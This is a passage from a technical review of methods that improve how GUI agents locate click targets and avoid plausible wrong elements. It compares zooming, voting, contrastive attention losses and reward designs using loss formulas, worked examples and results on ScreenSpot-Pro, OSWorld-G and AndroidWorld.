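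Structured input seems to help with crowded screens and inaccurate clicks, but there is little reason to expect it to help when an agent tends to choose a plausible but wrong option. A fair test would give the same model the same screens as pixels, as a tree of interface elements, and as both, with and without a plausible distractor, and count how often it chose the distractor with each format.

### What the gains cost and measure

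The table gives the number of times the grounding model runs for each click. Where possible, it compares methods on the same model.

| Method | Runs per click | Failure it mainly treats | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomClick | 7 | Small targets, and distant distractors if the first crop is right | UI-Venus-7B: 50.3% to 65.7% |
| UI-Zoomer | 8, or 9 with a zoom | Small targets on which the answers disagree | UI-Venus-7B: 50.0% to 61.8% |
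| MVP | 5, or 3 for Qwen3-VL models | Unstable answers and small targets | UI-TARS-1.5-7B: 41.9% to 56.1% |
| BAMI | 4 to 6, plus 2 by the selector | Small targets and confusion between candidates | UI-TARS-1.5-7B: 40.8% to 51.9% |
| FocusUI | 1, after retraining | Mainly computing cost | FocusUI-7B: 48.3% to 46.5% with half the tokens |
| Numbered marks | 1, plus an element detector | Poor aim | No comparable result |
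| Accessibility tree | 1, with a longer text input | Poor aim and crowding | No comparable result |

The number of model runs is only a rough measure of computation. UI-Zoomer's eight answers all concern the same image, so suitable software can process the image once and reuse the result. ZoomClick's quarter-screen images and crops all differ, so each must be processed separately. BAMI's selector can also be much larger than the model it corrects.

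The studies of ZoomClick, UI-Zoomer, MVP, BAMI and FocusUI measured accuracy, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of correct steps, but none reports how many clicks landed on distractors before and after the change. Most misses by small models land on another element, so a gain of 10 or 15 points probably includes many clicks that would otherwise have hit the wrong element. Some of those would have been poorly aimed clicks that missed tiny icons, which a larger image corrects without making the model any better at rejecting a competing button.

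Accuracy could rise while the most harmful errors stay the same. Suppose a model misses 40 targets in 100, and in 10 of those misses it clicks a "Pay now" button that fits the instruction almost as well as the target. If zooming corrects 15 of the other misses, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the agent still makes 10 unwanted payments. Running an element detector on the clicks from these experiments would show how often this happens.

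The models in these experiments also have much more room for improvement than the best current models. GPT-6 Astra already hits more than 90% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets, so no method could add 15 points to its score. Its remaining errors may come mostly from hard choices between similar elements, where zooming and voting help least, but no one seems to have published tests of these methods on it.

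## Training models to reject distractors

Zooming and voting leave a model's weights unchanged, so a model that tends to choose "Pay now" over "Review details" keeps that tendency. Training can change that tendency, but ordinary training examples don't indicate which other elements the model should avoid.

### What target coordinates leave out

An ordinary grounding example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the target's box. Developers convert the centre of the box into coordinates and train the model to write them. The penalty depends only on the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

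$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coord}} = -\sum_{k} \log P(c_k \mid s, q, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

On the 0 to 1000 scale, "Review details" is centred at 667 and "Pay now" at 758. Suppose a model gives the first digit a 60% probability of being 6 and 40% of being 7. The penalty for this digit is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, whether the 40% on 7 comes from confusion with "Pay now" or from uncertainty about where "Review details" is.

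Training then makes 6 more likely and 7 less likely, which reduces the chance of a click on "Pay now". But the example doesn't record the button at 758, so training never directly compares the two buttons. Training also supplies the correct earlier digits when the model predicts later ones, so the model gets no feedback on what it would have written after a 7.

### Learning from observed distractors

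After analysing wrong clicks, Zhang and colleagues developed ConClick, a method for training models to reject distractors. They ran GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B on training examples from Click100K and selected cases where both models clicked the same wrong element. They kept a case only if Gemini 3.5 Flash judged that the labelled target fitted the instruction and the clicked element did not. This produced 4,292 target-distractor pairs, to which they added the same number of ordinary examples sampled across Click100K's 86 subsets.

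ConClick compares the attention that the two elements receive from the last token of the input. It takes the attention scores before the model converts them into weights, from 32 heads in each of six layers. Learned weights combine these into one score $s_i$ for each visual token. If a region $B$ contains $N$ visual tokens, its score is

$$S(B) = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i}\right).$$

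For a button with two tokens that score 2 and 0, this gives 1.43, compared with 1 for a plain average. High-scoring tokens therefore count for more, but dividing by $N$ prevents a large panel from scoring highly just because it has many tokens.

The listwise loss compares the target's region $B^+$ with several others at once. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains the target, the observed distractor $B^-$ and up to three other regions that currently have the highest scores:

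$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(B^+)}}{\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} e^{S(B)}}.$$

The pairwise loss compares only the target and the observed distractor, and a margin $m = 0.3$ encourages a clear lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,m + S(B^-) - S(B^+)}\right).$$

Suppose the target, "Review details", scores 2.0, "Pay now" scores 1.5 and three other elements score 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The target's share of the listwise sum is 43%, so the listwise loss is 0.85. The pairwise loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.60$. ConClick adds half the pairwise loss to the listwise loss, for a total of 1.15. If training lowers the score of "Pay now" to 0.5, the listwise loss falls to 0.67, the pairwise loss to 0.26 and the total to 0.80. ConClick adds a tenth of this total to the coordinate loss during most of training, and a twentieth during a short final stage.

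These losses change the model's attention scores, but the coordinates it writes determine where it clicks. The losses therefore help only if the model uses the same internal information to compute attention scores and to write coordinates.

ConClick also does little to train models to reject the distractors closest to the target. Visual tokens that overlap both the target and the distractor don't count towards either score. If the target or the distractor has no tokens left, the pair contributes only coordinate training. Two small icons inside a single visual token therefore provide no contrastive training, although crowding is most likely when icons are this close.

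### What each part of ConClick contributed

Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, each on 8,584 examples. The table shows their results on ScreenSpot-Pro as shares of all predictions. The last column covers background clicks and unusable answers.

| Training | Click accuracy | Element errors | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Random examples, coordinates only | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
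| ConClick's examples, coordinates only | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| ConClick's examples, with listwise loss | 64.3% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| ConClick's examples, with pairwise loss | 64.2% | 32.1% | 3.7% |
| ConClick's examples, with both losses | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |

Ordinary training on random examples produced 5.2 of the 11.3 points gained, the choice of examples added 2.5, and the contrastive losses added 3.6. Some of the 5.2 points may come from the change in answer format, because the untrained model used a different prompt and wrote its coordinates in pixels. The 2.5 points probably come from using harder examples, since half of ConClick's examples are ones that two other models got wrong. They can't come from direct comparison with distractors, because coordinate training ignores the distractor's box.

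Full training made the model much better at landing on some element but only slightly better at avoiding the wrong ones. On the benchmark's 1,581 targets, misses fell from 716 to 537. Clicks on wrong elements fell by only a tenth, from 535 to 479, while other misses fell by two thirds, from 181 to 58. About nine in ten of the remaining misses hit another element, up from three in four. These are net changes, so training may have corrected more than 56 wrong-element clicks while turning some background clicks into new ones.

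The contrastive losses reduced the errors they were meant to reduce. They accounted for about a third of the accuracy gain but more than half of the fall in element errors (2.0 of 3.5 points). Coordinate training on the same examples mostly reduced other kinds of misses.

On OSWorld-G, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.2% and element errors fell from 29.2% to 24.1%. On MMBench-GUI, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.3% and element errors fell from 14.7% to 13.1%. Most of the gain on both benchmarks came from fewer element errors. The pattern on ScreenSpot-Pro is probably different because its targets are tiny, which leaves more room for improvement in aim.

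Averaged over the three benchmarks, the contrastive losses added about 0.9 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 1.0 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Checking other regions with ReClick

ReClick uses ConClick's region scores at inference time. After the model predicts a first click on the whole screenshot, ReClick divides the screen into four overlapping crops, each 60% of the screen's width and height, and keeps the two with the highest scores. It adds a smaller crop around the first click, enlarges all three and has the model predict a new click in each.

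This means ReClick can recover from a first click on a distant distractor. When a first click on the "Payment details" link makes ZoomClick crop out the "Review details" button, one of ReClick's right-hand crops, which begin at pixel 768, would still include the button, but ReClick would have to select that crop.

For each of the four clicks, ReClick then calculates the probability the model assigns to its coordinates in the other views that include that location. It also measures how close the click is to the other clicks. It puts the two measures on a common scale, adds them, and chooses the click with the highest total.

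Zhang and colleagues also ran ZoomClick and MVP and counted their element errors. The table shows the results on ScreenSpot-Pro for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and for Qwen3-VL-8B after ConClick training.

| Method | UI-TARS accuracy | UI-TARS element errors | ConClick accuracy | ConClick element errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.7% | 33.0% | 66.0% | 30.3% |
| ZoomClick | 57.2% | 35.5% | 66.9% | 29.6% |
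| MVP | 59.8% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 27.4% |
| ReClick | 61.2% | 30.6% | 72.4% | 25.9% |

ZoomClick raised the accuracy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B by almost eight points but also increased clicks on wrong elements. It did the same with GTA1-7B. ReClick reduced element errors for all three models, and its 4.4-point reduction for the ConClick model was larger than the reduction from training.

Most of ReClick's gain comes from examining other parts of the screen. Accuracy was 66.3% with only the crop around the first click, almost the same as with no crops. Replacing the learned region scores with a fixed measure of attention lowered accuracy only from 72.4% to 72.2%, so the contrastive training contributes little to ReClick's choice of crops. ReClick processes up to four images per click, so it needs more computation than answering once.

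### Penalising attention outside the target

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *V2P*, use no labelled distractors. They start from GUI-Actor, which chooses a square of the screen by its attention weight, and penalise weight on squares outside the target's box. If $a_i$ is the weight on square $i$ and $a_k$ the weight on the target's square, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \notin \text{target}} |w_i|\, a_i, \qquad |w_i| = a_k\, a_i.$$

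Suppose the target has a weight of 0.5, "Pay now" has 0.3 and twenty background squares have 0.01 each. "Pay now" adds $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.045$ to the loss, and the background squares add 0.001 in total. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the strongest competitor, even though the method uses no information about which squares contain buttons.

However, the penalty is weak when the model gives a distractor much more attention than the target. If "Pay now" has an attention weight of 0.9 and the target only 0.01, the loss from "Pay now" is 0.008. GUI-Actor's original loss still applies, and it already discourages attention outside the target because the weights must sum to one. This contradicts the claim that existing losses fail to penalise such attention.

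V2P also trains the model to match its attention to a bell curve centred on the target. Taken literally, the published settings make the curve's standard deviation equal to the target's full width and height. Only about 15% of the ideal attention would then fall on the target, and some of the rest would fall on neighbouring elements, which works against the aim of the suppression loss.

V2P-7B reached 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor-7B trained on the same data. Its accuracy was 47.5% without the bell curve and 44.3% without either addition. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined 182 targets that V2P hit and GUI-Actor missed. They attribute 92 of these gains to less "background distraction", but their definition of background includes all the other buttons on the screen.

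V2P's improvement looks more modest when measured by the element errors that Zhang and colleagues counted. On ScreenSpot-Pro, V2P-7B clicked the wrong element in 41.7% of predictions, compared with 43.8% for GUI-Actor-7B. Most of its gain on that benchmark came from fewer misses of other kinds. The difference in element errors was larger on OSWorld-G, with 36.1% for V2P-7B and 42.4% for GUI-Actor-7B. V2P's developers acknowledge that it can still confuse similar icons and that its attention can spread widely in cluttered layouts.

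### Rewards for clicks

In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, give partial credit to near misses instead. The model predicts a box, and one part of the reward depends on the distance $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ between its centre and the target's:

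$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the target's width and height. The other part measures the overlap between two bell curves, one for each box. Each part is at most 1.

The reward for a wrong prediction depends on where the predicted box is, regardless of what a click there would press. A model that should click "Review details" but predicts the box of "Pay now" gets 0.09 for distance and 0.55 for overlap, about a third of the maximum. It would get the same reward for predicting a box of the same size over blank space 44 pixels below the target. Predicting the box of a distant "Log out" link gets almost nothing.

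Training can encourage clicks on a flanker, a distractor next to the target, because it compares the reward for each of the eight answers to an instruction with their average. Suppose four answers choose the flanker "Pay now" and four choose "Log out", which earns a lower reward. The "Pay now" answers are above average, so training makes them more likely. This may help move a model towards the target early in training, but it is the wrong feedback for a model that already confuses the flanker with the target.

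A reward that gave partial credit raised overall accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 to 93.3%, from 87.4% with a hit-or-miss reward. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model reached 47.5%. Tang, Gu and colleagues did not report how often the model chose the wrong element, so the improvement may come mainly from more precise clicking.

*InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models that repeatedly choose the same wrong element. For example, a model asked to use the camera to search for an object may click "Camera" every time and never try "Google Lens". If every attempt gets the same reward, training can't favor one over another.

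They therefore have the model propose several points in one answer. With $N$ points, of which the $k$-th is the first correct one, the reward for accuracy is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{Nk} & \text{if a point hits the target,} \\ -1/N & \text{if none does.} \end{cases}$$

When the correct target is "Google Lens", an answer with only "Camera" gets a reward of −1. The reward is 0.5 if the model adds "Google Lens" in second place, 0.71 if it lists "Google Lens" first, and 1 if it proposes "Google Lens" alone. This encourages the model to propose alternatives when its first choice is wrong and to give a single answer when it is right. Points that lie nearly on a line get −1, which discourages the model from sweeping across the screen.

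Counting only the first point it predicted, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with this method, compared with 47.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. On targets that the base model had missed in all sixteen attempts, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 17.4%. These results are consistent with the model having learned to choose between elements more accurately, but counting how often it chose the wrong element would test that more directly.

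A model can also learn from likely misses without any labels. In *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each instruction sixteen times, and the method treats the answer with the most confident coordinates as provisionally correct. Training then makes the eight answers farthest from it less likely, excluding any that fall within 5% of the screen's dimensions, or 96 pixels horizontally on a screen 1920 pixels wide. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 24.9% to 33.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Because of the minimum distance, the method never treats a neighbouring toolbar icon as a mistake. Training may also discourage correct clicks when the provisional answer is wrong, such as when the model chooses "Pay now" but the correct target is "Review details".

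### Language cues in crowded photographs

In crowded photographs, other objects can hide part of the target or leave it very small. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects*, address this by training a small network to predict the meaning of an object's label from its visual features. If $o_i$ is the network's output for object $i$ and $t_i$ is a vector for its written label, the loss is the average over labelled objects of

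$$1 - \cos(o_i, t_i).$$

The model then combines these predicted cues with the original features. It needs the labels only during training.

On CrowdHuman, which has about 23 people per image, the method reached an average precision of 72.8, compared with 67.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also outperformed the original model on three photo datasets not used in training, scoring 32.1 against 19.5 on CityPersons. That comparison did not include a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language cues.

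The loss draws each object towards its own label but does not separate it from its neighbours. This might help a GUI agent recognise a small or partly covered printer icon. It would help less with two "Pay now" buttons for different invoices, because their labels are identical. Park, Kim and colleagues did not test the loss on any interfaces.

### New distractors and whole tasks

Training can improve results on familiar arrangements without teaching a model to handle new ones, as happened with image classifiers trained on flankers (objects placed beside the target) at one spacing. Fine-tuning on altered web pages made UI-TARS-1.5-7B worse on average. Results on unfamiliar screens are therefore more informative than results on screens like those in training.

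ConClick, V2P, GUI-G² and InfiGUI-G1 all improved on benchmarks outside their training data, so they did more than memorise particular distractors. But none of the four original studies tested them on whole tasks, or by inserting new icons, changing the gap between elements or adding pop-ups. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with extra windows, InfiGUI-G1-7B was about as robust as two models without its training method.

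Most evidence on whole tasks comes from two other methods. Liu, Tang and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter grounding model with GPT-4o as the planner on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. Training the grounding model only on likely misses raised the number of completed tasks from 29 (25.0%) to 34 (29.3%). A version also trained on likely hits completed 35.

In *Beyond Binary*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, BBCritic, to rank an agent's proposed actions. Like ConClick, it learns by comparing correct actions with wrong ones. The first training stage uses other elements on the same screen as the wrong choices, about 58 per example. The second uses about 25 actions that another model proposed and that differed from the recorded one, although some of these may have been valid. An agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 25.5% to 30.2% when BBCritic chose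 among its proposed actions.

Both gains amount to only about five tasks, so chance could explain them. BBCritic's gains on single steps are larger and extend beyond its training data. It was trained only on phone screens, but it raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 66.8% to 81.0% on ScreenSpot-v2, which also covers desktop and web pages.

BBCritic still has trouble with plausible wrong actions. Sun, Fu and colleagues compared its scores for inefficient but valid actions and for distractors related to the task. The 7-billion-parameter version ranked the valid action higher in 52.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the best action above an inefficient one in 78.7% of pairs. An agent that relies on BBCritic may therefore choose well when the best action is among its proposals. When the best action is missing, the agent may be almost as likely to follow a distractor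 as to take a slower route that works.
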